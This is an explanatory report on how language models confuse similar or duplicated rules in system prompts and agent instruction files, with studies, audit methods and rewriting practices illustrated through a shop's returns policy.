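The last three versions need to be the same length, with the relevant rule in the same places in each. The evidence on position is mixed, since GPT-4o mini did worst on the last rules in Kutomanov's lists but *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* found no consistent pattern. The near-duplicates shouldn't always be next to the relevant rule, because a model may confuse neighbouring rules whatever their content. Each rule should also take a turn as the relevant one, so that one unusually hard rule can't distort the comparison. Only one rule applies to each message, so conflict can't be the cause, and the amount of work is the same throughout.

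The experiment wouldn't have to be large. Suppose the model is right 95% of the time with unrelated rules and 90% of the time with near-duplicates. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of trials needed for each version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.90)² ≈ 430

The same trials would help identify the source of the errors. At 90% accuracy, the model would make about 43 errors. If these were all substitutions spread evenly over the 19 wrong rules, about 11 would come from the five near-duplicates. If similarity were the main cause, most of the 43 would come from those five.

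But the trials have to be independent. Kutomanov's 642,430 replacements came from only 2,958 requests, or more than 200 per request, and one bad answer could spoil all the replacements in that request. Kutomanov cites a finding that related questions can make the true margin of error three times as large as a simple calculation gives. In that case the test would need nine times as many trials, or nearly 3,900. Asking one question per request, with a new set of rules each time, would avoid most of this problem.

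Strong models might make no errors in any version. After 430 trials without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.7%, or 700 mistakes a year for a shop with 100,000 annual requests. The experimenter would then need more trials or a harder task, such as a longer policy or customers who describe their case indirectly.

### How close existing studies come

No study described here meets all of these conditions, but several meet some of them:

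| Study | Varies similarity at a fixed number | A program checks the answers | Reports where errors came from | Tests the relevant item alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li (skills) | Yes | Yes, but some competitors may be correct | No | No |
| Zhu and colleagues (skills) | Yes | Yes | No | In a separate experiment |
| Wang and Sun (changing values) | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| *Instruction Capacity* (word rules) | No | Yes | No, but the answers are public | Yes |
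| Gupta and colleagues (problems) | Yes | Yes | Not in the main results | Yes |

The two skill studies varied similarity, and Wang and Sun controlled for length, but the studies that used rules or formatting instructions varied the number of instructions rather than their similarity. Whether similarity itself causes interference between rules therefore remains untested in these studies. The skill studies can't settle this, because choosing a skill from a list is only part of what a model does when it applies a rule.

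The mathematics test by Gupta and colleagues would need the fewest changes. It already has a fixed number of competitors, two levels of similarity and a version with the relevant problem alone. An experimenter would have to replace the problems with rules and record which rule each wrong answer came from. The wrong answers already collected in the original test might be traceable to particular problems in the same way. In one example, the correct answer is Julia's 178 remaining scones, but she also has 258 cookies, so a model that answers "258" has probably solved the wrong problem.

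## How common are near-duplicate instructions, and how can they be found?

Confusion between similar rules matters in practice only if real instructions contain many such rules. They seem to, although each study counts something different. The most detailed study of a single prompt is Mason's *Arbiter*, which examined the 1,490-line system prompt Claude Code used in February 2026.

### Inside one system prompt

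Mason's procedure had four steps:

1. Divide the prompt into blocks of consecutive text. There were 56.
2. Label each block with its category, its scope (the topics or tools it governs) and its force (a mandate, a prohibition, guidance or information).
3. Keep only the pairs whose labels make a problem possible, such as two blocks with overlapping scopes.
4. Check those pairs against five rules. A short program applies the simple ones, such as the rule against word-for-word repetition, and a language model applies those that need interpretation.

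The third step saves most of the work. Fifty-six blocks form 56 × 55 / 2 = 1,540 pairs, so five rules would require 7,700 checks. (Mason gives 15,680, which counts each pair twice and also pairs each block with itself.) Filtering left 100 to 200 pairs. Mason labelled 21 patterns by hand:

| Kind of pattern | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contradiction | 4 | Always use the to-do list tool, but never while committing code (saving a set of changes) |
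| Scope overlap | 13 | "Read a file before editing it" appears among the general rules and again under two tools |
| Unclear priority | 2 | General advice to run steps in parallel, and a workflow with a fixed order |
| Hidden dependency | 2 | Planning mode restricts the file-editing tools, and another rule forbids editing files from the command line |

The four contradictions are one disagreement about whether the agent should use the to-do list. The prompt contains two instructions to use it and two not to, and each of the first two conflicts with each of the last two. Repeating a rule that conflicts with another therefore increases the number of contradictions.

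Eight of the 13 scope overlaps clearly fit Mason's description of them as one constraint restated in two or three places with subtle differences. These eight come from four constraints, such as avoiding emoji, that each appear once as a general rule and again under two tools. Some of the others are different rules in tension with each other, such as a rule requiring short answers and one about citing sources for web searches.

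Mason judged that static checks could detect 20 of the 21 patterns. Once every block has labels, a program can flag two blocks with the same scope, or a mandate and a prohibition about the same tool, without interpreting the text. The figure of 20 is an opinion about what a checker could do, since Mason's own rule for scope overlaps used a language model. Someone also has to label the blocks first, and that step requires most of the interpretation. The paper identifies the one exception as the planning-mode problem in the text but as a different pair in the list. A single person labelled the patterns, with no second list to compare them against, so the number the method missed is unknown.

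In October 2026, Mason corrected the paper but left the 21 patterns unchanged. The corrections concern a separate search in which language models took turns reading the prompts of three coding agents and noting anything interesting, which produced 152 findings. Mason withdrew the claims that a person had reviewed every finding and that the models had confirmed each other's, so the 152 findings are not a count of confirmed faults. Each model had instructions not to repeat earlier findings. Mason also now presents the claim that different models find different kinds of problem as a hypothesis, and acknowledges stopping two of the three searches early.

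### From the text to the model's behaviour

The 21 patterns are features of the text, not observed errors. Mason rated the four contradictions "critical", meaning certain to cause incorrect behaviour, but a later experiment suggests otherwise. *Imperative Interference* (Mason, 2026) tested the same prompt on four models with 22 messages, each designed to show whether the model followed one particular block. One message tested whether the model kept the to-do list out of commits, which was the correct way to resolve one of the contradictions. With the prompt in English, Claude Haiku 4.5 did this in all three trials (a score of 1.00) and Gemini Flash 2.0 did it in none (0.00).

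Mason then removed blocks to see how they affected each other. Only 22 of the 56 could be removed without breaking the agent's tools or security rules. With Haiku and the English prompt, removing any one of these blocks lowered the average score on the 22 messages, but in a Spanish translation of the prompt, most removals raised it.

One of these blocks repeats the instruction to use the to-do list, so removing it is the closest thing to a test of duplication. Its removal lowered the average score by 0.090 in English and raised it by 0.057 in Spanish, so the repetition seems to have helped in English and hurt in Spanish. The message written for that block can account for at most 1/22, or 0.045, of the change, so the repetition must also have affected how well Haiku followed other blocks.

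Mason's explanation is that commands carry a different social force in different languages. Rewriting the commit restriction as a plain list of what is disabled and what is required reduced the variation between languages by 81%, and most of the reduction came from Haiku. Before Mason rewrote three Spanish commands as statements, removing pairs of blocks raised the average score by 0.010. Afterward, removing them lowered it by 0.055. Some blocks Mason had not rewritten changed in the same direction.

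These results are fragile. Each message had only three trials, a program translated the prompt, and nobody who speaks the languages checked the translation. Every removal was compared with the same full-prompt score, so if that score happened to be high in English or low in Spanish, all the effects in that language would shift together. Mason didn't test whether the difference between the two languages was larger than chance would produce. The study also didn't compare similar blocks with unrelated ones, so it can't show whether similarity caused the effects.

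Removing one block at a time is a poor way to study duplicates. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) points out that when two instructions cover the same requirement, each can look unnecessary because the other still works. Deleting both then causes a failure that didn't appear when either was deleted alone. To rule this out completely, an experimenter would have to test every combination of blocks, which is 2^22, or about 4.2 million, for 22 removable blocks.

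### How copies accumulate

Writers often have a good reason to repeat a rule. For example, "Read a file before editing it" is useful next to each tool that edits files. The copies in Claude Code's prompt agreed with each other when Mason examined them, but someone who later changes the rule may find only one of them. Mason also suspects that separate teams, or people working at different times, wrote the to-do list mandate and the commit restriction, although the only evidence is the text itself.

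Many software projects keep instructions for coding agents in files named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, and development tools sometimes add their own instructions to these files. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, examined the instructions of 5,998 projects and found that 93 contained blocks inserted by a development tool. A maintainer who didn't write those blocks is unlikely to check them against the rest of the file.

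Chakrabarti traced 247,694 instructions through the histories of 1,867 projects and found that the number of instructions in a file more than tripled over its lifetime. The longer an instruction had been in a file, the less likely anyone was to delete it. Chakrabarti thinks this is because people forget why they added it, and only 0.9% of the instructions included the reason. If nobody knows whether an old instruction still matters, adding a new version beside it is safer than replacing it.

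Copies in separate files can drift apart too. Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, compared 386 pairs of sections on the same topic from different instruction files in the same project:

| Relationship between the two sections | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same guidance in different words | 32.6% |
| Different but compatible guidance | 51.3% |
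| Guidance that would lead to different behaviour | 16.1% |
| Guidance that no agent could follow together | 0% |

In one project, Dawarich, the instruction to agents in AGENTS.md is to check JavaScript formatting with the program Prettier, but the instruction in CLAUDE.md is to use Biome. Such differences are easy to miss. Where a project had both files, their topics typically overlapped by 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1, but their headings overlapped by only 0.27, so someone who edited a section in one file and searched for its heading would often not find its counterpart in the other.

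These figures are more relevant to maintenance than to interference, because different agents may read different files, and half of the pairs applied to different parts of the project. Most projects also avoid the problem. Of the 2,388 projects in Zarzycki's census that had both files, 1,722 used one file only to point to the other, and 598 kept separate content in each.

A missed copy can still cause mistakes if an agent relies on it. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) reports that agents used an outdated test command in 78 of 80 runs and an outdated procedure in 55 of 80. They used an outdated file location in none of 84 runs, because the task led them to the right file. With the corrected line, no agent made any of these mistakes. But each run had either the outdated line or the corrected one, so the results don't show which an agent would follow if it saw both.

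### Duplication in larger collections

Documents written for people have the same problem. In *Can Clone Detection Support Quality Assessments of Requirements Specifications?*, Juergens, Deissenboeck and colleagues (2010) searched 28 software requirements documents, totaling 8,667 pages, for passages of at least 20 words that occurred more than once. To catch copies with trivial changes, their program first removed common words such as "the" and reduced the others to their stems. On average, repeated passages made up 13.6% of a document. The figure ranged from zero to 71.6% and did not correlate with document length.

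In a published standard for car multimedia systems, researchers found two copies of a description that differed by one sentence. Only one copy warned that a certain parameter was unavailable in some cases. The researchers couldn't tell whether the difference was a mistake without asking the engineers, and a model that reads both copies can't ask them.

Figures for newer collections written for models vary widely. *SkillCenter* (2026) reports that 11.5% of the skills in a large library closely matched the wording of at least one other skill, rising to about 27% among those from GitHub. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found near-duplicates among 2.8% of 2,756 real tools, or 0.5% with a stricter similarity threshold. Each near-duplicate matched another tool from the same provider, where it is normal for several names to pair verbs such as "list", "get" and "create"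 with the same object. An agent that uses one large set of tools may therefore have more similar tools to choose between than one that uses several small sets from different providers.

*Beyond the Prompt* (2025) found that 28.7% of the lines in rule files for the Cursor coding tool were exact duplicates. Much of this duplication came from lines copied between projects or from a shared template, so a model working on one project may be given only one copy.

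Contradictions are rarer than repetition but still fairly common. In *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (dos Santos, Costa and colleagues, 2026), a language model flagged conflicting instructions in 28 of 100 files, and a researcher confirmed the conflicts in 16 of them. One of these files named two different folders for new components. The researcher checked only the flagged files, so the true number may be higher. About 81% of the files with confirmed conflicts had at least 200 lines, compared with 42% of all the files. Longer files have many more pairs of instructions that could conflict. Doubling the number of blocks from 56 to 112 raises the number of pairs from 1,540 to 6,216.

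### Auditing the returns policy

A program that looks for repeated text is an easy way to start an audit. Juergens and colleagues found that in one document, 98% of the matches they inspected were false alarms, mostly page footers. After an average of ten minutes' adjustment per document, 99% of the matches were genuine. But the program would miss both kinds of near-duplicate in the shop's policy, because the rules for opened and unopened items are only seven words long and the restated rule for electronics uses different words.

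A more thorough audit begins by listing each rule's trigger, action and scope:

| Rule | Trigger | Action | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Item is opened | Store credit within 30 days of purchase | All returns |
| B | Item is unopened | Full refund within 60 days of purchase | All returns |
| C | Item is opened | Store credit within 30 days of delivery | Returned electronics |
| D | Customer wants gift wrapping | Wrap the order | New orders |

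The list should include instructions in tool descriptions. Anthropic moved many tool definitions from the system prompt to a separate part of the input between two versions of Claude Code that Mason compared. The model still receives these definitions, but an audit of the system prompt alone would miss any rules they repeat.

The next step is to pair rules with overlapping triggers. *Beyond Similarity* compares only rules that share a category tag. Here, comparing only rules tagged "returns" excludes D and leaves three of the six pairs. Requiring that both rules can apply to the same item would also discard the pair A and B, which is the most important one in a search for interference. Triggers should therefore count as overlapping if they concern the same feature, such as the item's condition.

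For each remaining pair, the auditor writes a test case on each side of the boundary between the rules. Suppose that a customer's headphones arrived seven days after purchase:

| Pair | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Opened, day 20: store credit | Unopened, day 20: full refund |
| A and C | Opened, day 29: store credit under both rules | Opened, day 33: refusal under A, store credit under C |
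| B and C | Unopened, day 20: full refund | Opened, day 20: store credit |

Running both cases matters because a model that offers everyone store credit would pass the first test for A and B and fail only the second. Repeating that pair's cases on day 45 would help tell a substitution from a recombination. Writing the day 33 case shows that A and C conflict before the case is run on any model.

Each case has to be run many times to catch occasional mistakes. If the model makes a mistake 5% of the time, 60 runs have a 95% chance of catching at least one, since 1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95. With two cases per pair and 60 runs per case, testing all 1,540 pairs of blocks in a prompt like Claude Code's would take 184,800 runs, while testing the 100 to 200 pairs left after filtering would take 12,000 to 24,000. When a pair does produce errors, the auditor can repeat the test without the competing rule to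 confirm that rule is the cause, before deciding how to rewrite or separate the two.

A language model can help with the comparison, but someone has to ask it to. *ConInstruct* (2025) found that models, especially proprietary ones, were good at detecting conflicting requirements when that was their task, but usually didn't mention the conflict when they were simply responding to the same instructions. A customer-service model may therefore handle thousands of returns without reporting a contradiction in its instructions that it could have found in a single audit.

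## Which writing practices reduce the confusion?

Once an audit has found two rules that a model confuses, the shop can reword them or change what the model sees and does before it answers. Much of the evidence for these practices comes from tests with many unrelated instructions, and most of the rest comes from tests with tools and answer options. Nobody appears to have rewritten a pair of near-duplicate rules and counted how often the model substituted one for the other before and after.

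### Merging restatements

The shop's policy gives the time limit for opened items twice, counting from purchase in one place and from delivery in the section on electronics. Merging the two lines leaves only one instruction, so the model can't confuse them. The main drawback is having to decide which version to keep.

*JTPRO* (Ghoshal, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) automates a similar step for tool descriptions. In its synthetic collection of 124 business tools, some kinds of parameter, such as dates and identifiers, appeared in up to 77 tools. The program moves the shared explanation into one general rule and leaves a short pointer in each tool. It also rewrites instructions and descriptions after comparing the model's mistakes with correct examples. Together, these changes raised the rate of fully correct tool calls by 5% to 20% relative to strong alternatives, but the figure doesn't show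 how much merging contributed.

A shared rule has to be in the context window whenever the model needs it. If a search program loads the line about opened items but not the line that says to count from delivery, the model has to guess the starting date.

### Stating the difference

The rules for opened and unopened items can't be merged into one remedy, so the shop has to make them easier to tell apart. One way is to put the deciding condition first. In "store credit within 30 days if the item is opened", a model processes the remedy without access to the condition that follows. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) provide indirect support in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, where repeating a multiple-choice prompt helped more when the answer options came before the question, probably because the second copy let models process the options after the question. The shop's two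 lines already put the condition first, so this change wouldn't improve them.

Writers can also name the competing rule. Ghoshal and colleagues describe a model that had two tools, "get_all_countries" and "get_countries_list", and chose the more general one for a request about investment. After their program added a line to each description saying that one tool was for general requests and the other for investment, the model chose correctly. The example is close to the shop's problem because the tools are near-duplicates, but it is a single case.

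Naming the competing rule can also add to the confusion. In the basketball problem from *RULEARENA*, the correct exception mentioned another exception by name, and the model wrongly applied that one. Referring to the other rule's condition without repeating its remedy is probably safer, so that "full refund" never appears in the line about opened items.

The names themselves can also be more distinct. Bodner (2026), in *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models*, tested this on Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe that takes a text and a list of options and gives each option a probability. One set of options consisted of invented tools with names like "Mossgate Queue", which combine a made-up brand with a word for what the tool does. The effect of adding a one-line description depended on how clear the names already were:

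| Options | Change in Jev's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Tools with invented names | +25.0 points |
| Tools with vague names (MetaTool) | +10.7 points |
| Customer requests with clear names (CLINC150) | −1.0 point |
| Legal clauses with clear names (LEDGAR) | −0.4 points |

With the invented names, descriptions also raised six other models' scores by 16.8 to 39.8 points. The MetaTool figure may be too high, because the test questions were generated from the same descriptions that Bodner added.

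A description seems to help when it supplies information the name lacks. "Opened" and "unopened" are similar but clear, so these results give little reason to expect that explaining them would help. Bodner varied how informative the names were, but not how similar they were to each other.

Worked examples could also mark the boundary between two rules, such as "headphones out of the box but never used: opened item". Adding labelled examples that resembled the text in question raised Jev's accuracy on new items by 7.7 points. But accuracy fell by 3.9 points when 30% of the examples in the pool had randomly chosen wrong labels, and by 7.0 points when the wrong labels came from the most similar options. An outdated example that links an opened item to a refund could therefore do more harm than one that links it to gift wrapping.

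If the shop decides that all limits count from delivery, the three returns lines could become:

- Count every time limit from the delivery date.
- First check whether the customer has opened the item.
- Opened item: store credit within 30 days. If the customer hasn't opened it, use the factory-sealed rule.
- Factory-sealed item: full refund within 60 days. If the customer has opened it, use the opened-item rule.

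This version is longer, and the new name may cause confusion. A jumper may never have had a factory seal, so the shop would have to define "factory-sealed" for clothes. Customers will also keep writing "unopened", which looks more like "opened" than like "factory-sealed". The second line is meant to make the model determine the item's condition before it looks for a matching rule. The shop can use the test cases from the audit to check whether the new version works better.

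### Defined terms and capital letters

Lawyers deal with a similar problem by defining a term once, capitalizing it, and using it for the same thing throughout a contract. The shop could define an "Opened Item" as one whose inner packaging the customer has broken, even if the customer never used the product. This would settle borderline cases and keep later writers from restating the condition slightly differently. However, "Opened Item" and "Unopened Item" would be just as easy to confuse, because the names still look alike.

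Some drug names are so alike that pharmacy staff pick the wrong one, so many labels and computer systems capitalize the letters that differ, as in "hydrALAZINE" and "hydrOXYzine". The evidence for this "tall man" lettering is mixed. In laboratory experiments published in 2006, Ruth Filik and colleagues found that the capitals helped people tell two names apart if they knew what the capitals were for, but didn't make people less likely to confuse the names in memory. In 2016, Zhong and colleagues reported no significant fall in likely mix-ups at 42 American children's hospitals after the lettering came into use.

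If a shop wrote "UNopened", the effect would be even less certain. Unusual capitals can change how a model splits a word into tokens, which might make the word more distinctive or just less familiar. Capitals used for general emphasis had almost no effect in Bodner's tests, where a line telling Jev in capitals to think carefully changed its accuracy by 0.25 points. Such a line contains no information about which option is right.

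### Choosing in two stages

In a long manual, the model could first choose a group of rules and then choose one rule within it. Li tested this with libraries of up to 120 skills, arranged in groups of three similar ones. For libraries of at least 60 skills, the approximate results were:

| Model | One choice from the whole list | Group first, then skill |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 45% | 83–85% |
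| GPT-4o | 63% | 72% |

This is one of the few practices that anyone has tested on similar items, but the gain is hard to interpret because some of the errors would have been harmless. As in the earlier test with added competitors, the groups held near-synonyms such as "Calculate Sum" and "Compute Total", and only one skill in each group counted as correct.

If all three skills in a group did the same job, only the choice of group would matter. With two stages, GPT-4o mini must have chosen the right group at least 83% of the time, because it could reach the right skill only through that group. With the whole list, it chose the right group between 45% and 100% of the time. The two-stage method may therefore have prevented many real errors, or it may have prevented none and only made the model more likely to pick the skill Li marked as correct.

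The attention formula also suggests that grouping does little about the closest competitors, because they stay together in the second stage. Suppose that a library has 120 skills. Two score 1 below the right skill and the other 117 score 6 below it:

| Change | Weight on the right skill |
|---|---|
| None | 0.49 |
| Remove the 117 dissimilar skills | 0.58 |
| Keep all 120, but reword the two similar skills so that they score 3 below | 0.72 |

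With these illustrative values, rewording two descriptions helps more than removing 117 others. These figures are weights and Li's are accuracies, so they don't conflict, but the weights are a reason to make similar rules distinct before sorting them into groups.

A second stage also takes time, and a wrong first choice excludes the right rule. If a model chooses the right group 95% of the time and then the right rule within that group 90% of the time, it finds the right rule in about 86% of cases (0.95 × 0.90). Two stages would be excessive for a policy with two returns rules, but in a manual of several hundred pages, a first choice between returns, repairs and deliveries would be easy and would remove most of the text.

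### Loading only the rules that apply

A search program can narrow the options before the model chooses. *Semantic Tool Discovery for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model called tools more accurately when a program had selected a few relevant ones from a set of 121. In *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026), accuracy fell by 10 to 16 percentage points when the model received 100 candidates, even though the right one was nearly always among them.

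Most such programs select text that resembles the request, so they tend to select near-duplicates together. A search for "opened headphones" would probably return both of the shop's similar rules and leave out the one about gift wrapping, which the model was unlikely to confuse with them anyway. Ghoshal and colleagues found that narrowing a large set of tools to the 20 most relevant only partly prevented the loss of accuracy. The program could return a single item, but then it has to choose between the near-duplicates itself. In *Semantic Tool Discovery*, the top result was right 92.1% of the time, and a model that receives only that result can't recover when it is wrong.

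*ToolChoiceConfusion* (2026) proposes showing an agent only the tools that the current step requires. In a task such as finding an email and drafting a reply, the tools for searching, reading, drafting, sending and archiving are all relevant, but the agent has to search before doing anything else. The shop could apply the same idea by asking customers to tick a box saying whether they have opened the item. Its software would then give the model only the returns rule that applies, so the model couldn't substitute the other.

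Having software give the model only the rule that applies is the most thorough remedy for a pair of rules that the shop can't merge. It resembles the filters that removed revoked facts and withdrawn requests, which worked much better than telling the model to ignore them. But the software has to know in advance the fact that determines which rule applies. A customer who ticks the wrong box will get the wrong rule, and an order with one opened item and one sealed item needs a separate request for each.

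### Naming the rule before acting

The shop could also tell the model to name the applicable rule before it replies. In principle, this separates finding the rule from using it. The closest evidence comes from a word puzzle in *Step-by-step analogical reasoning in humans and neural networks*, by Russin, Kim and colleagues. Each puzzle combined two analogies, such as "library is to book as stable is to horse" and "story is to building as layer is to cake", without showing which words belonged together. "Library" belongs with "book", and "story" with "building", but it is tempting to pair "library" with "building" and "story" with "book". This mistake is called a recombination.

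When the wrong partners were similar in meaning, people were slower and less accurate, and the better Llama models were also less accurate. The researchers then gave some people controls for viewing one possible pairing at a time. These people took longer but were no more accurate overall. Those who spent more time on the correct pairing did better than those who spent more time on the wrong one, but they may have stayed on the correct pairing because they had already found the answer.

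Tests of step-by-step prompting on Llama models were inconclusive, and asking the models to write out each possible pairing before answering made them significantly worse. This is a reason not to tell the shop's model to "consider both returns rules", which would repeat the competing rule just before the answer. It might be safer to tell the model to state whether the customer has opened the item and then quote the one rule that applies. Nobody has compared the two instructions, though, and the Llama models are old. Many current models reason before they answer anyway.

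Quoting the rule also helps detect errors, even if it doesn't prevent them. A program can check the quotation against both the policy and the order to catch recombinations as well as substitutions. However, the quotation adds some text that the customer doesn't need to see.

### Repeating the rules

Repeating instructions near the end of the input has produced some of the largest reported gains. *MMMT-IF* (Epstein, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested models on conversations about images in which the user added up to six lasting requirements, such as starting every sentence with a certain letter. Listing all the requirements again at the end raised the share that models followed by an average of 22.3 percentage points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 77.1% to 97.4%.

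The requirements came from separate categories, so this tested many instructions rather than similar ones. The list also gathered requirements that had been scattered over as many as 20 turns, which may explain some of the gain. The shop's policy already has its requirements in one place.

Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, put a formatting instruction under a prominent heading and ended the prompt with a reminder to follow all formatting instructions. Compliance rose from between 67% and 88% to at least 90% in every condition. Mittal made both changes together, so the results don't show the effect of either alone. The ordinary prompt also included a writing task along with the question, while the prompt with the reminder contained only the question, so removing the writing task may explain part of the gain.

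A general reminder such as "Remember to follow the returns policy" wouldn't help a model choose between two rules, because it applies equally to both. A model that offers a full refund on opened headphones is already trying to follow the policy.

Leviathan and colleagues repeated the whole prompt word for word. Across seven models from 2024 and early 2025, this significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 tests and never significantly reduced it. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops didn't help, so the benefit came from the repeated content. When the models reasoned step by step, repetition helped in 5 of 28 tests, hurt in one and made no significant difference in the rest.

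The proposed explanation is that a second copy of the prompt lets a model use information from every other part when it processes each part. The shop's model normally processes the policy before the customer's message. If the policy appears again after the message, the model can use the fact that the customer has opened the headphones when it processes the line about opened items.

The attention formula shows why it matters what the shop repeats. If each returns rule scores 1 below the other when it doesn't apply, and exact copies score the same, the total weight on the right rule is:

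| What the prompt contains | Opened item | Unopened item |
|---|---|---|
| Each rule once | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Both rules twice | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| The opened-item rule twice | 0.84 | 0.58 |

Repeating both rules doesn't change the balance between them, so any benefit must come from the model processing them with the request already in context. Repeating only one rule helps when that rule applies but makes mistakes more likely when it doesn't. For example, a shop that adds a second warning about opened items after a complaint could cause more mistakes with sealed ones.

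Repeating a rule exactly is safer than repeating it with small changes. A copy that says "delivery" instead of "purchase" attracts nearly as much attention as an exact copy, but it passes on a different starting date. So if the shop wants to repeat its rules, a program should generate every copy from a single source. This reasoning comes from the formula, and no experiment has compared exact copies of a rule with slightly altered ones.

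### Layout and length

No layout has proved best for every model. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five models between 10 and 160 rules for an essay, formatted as a markdown list, plain lines, prose or a table. With 80 rules, almost no answer followed all of them in any format, though this is a strict standard because an answer fails if it breaks a single rule.

Differences between formats were mostly small. The one large difference was for Gemini 3.5 Flash with 40 rules, where compliance was 18.1 percentage points lower when the rules were in prose than when they were in plain lines. Many of its answers in the affected formats contained fragments of reasoning and no essay. The effect of placement varied by model. With 160 rules, moving them from the system prompt to the user's message raised compliance by 6.6 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and lowered it by 8.7 for Gemini.

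Most of Eliav's rules required or banned particular words, so the experiment doesn't show whether a table makes similar rules easier to tell apart. It does suggest that a shop should repeat its tests when it changes models, because a layout that works well with one model may not work well with another.

Deleting unnecessary rules saves money more reliably than it improves results. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested four coding agents with and without instruction files. Files written by a model raised costs by 20% to 23% and did not significantly change how many tasks the agents completed. With files written by developers, the success rate was 2.4% higher on average, but this could have been chance. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) also detected no gain in correctness from such files in three Python projects, but it could have missed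 a gain smaller than 10 to 15 points.

The agents did act on these files. They used a program called uv an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it, and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files. Gloaguen and colleagues suggest that the extra instructions make tasks harder, and recommend including only requirements that the agent can't find in the project's other documentation. Neither study counted confusions between instructions, so the main argument for shorter files is cost.

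### Replacing rules with principles

Replacing some detailed rules with broad principles can also make a specification less crowded. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also removed much of the detailed guidance on style. OpenAI reasoned that more capable models need judgment in cases their instructions don't cover. It didn't present the change as a test of interference, and a model's behaviour could change after such a revision for many reasons other than reduced interference.

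Having fewer rules leaves fewer pairs to confuse, but principles can conflict, and a model needs judgment to apply them. The shop could write that it gives money back only for goods it can sell as new. From that, a model could work out that opened headphones don't qualify for a refund, and it would have some guidance when a customer returns a box with a torn seal and untouched contents. The 30-day limit for store credit would still have to be a rule, because the model couldn't work it out from the principle.
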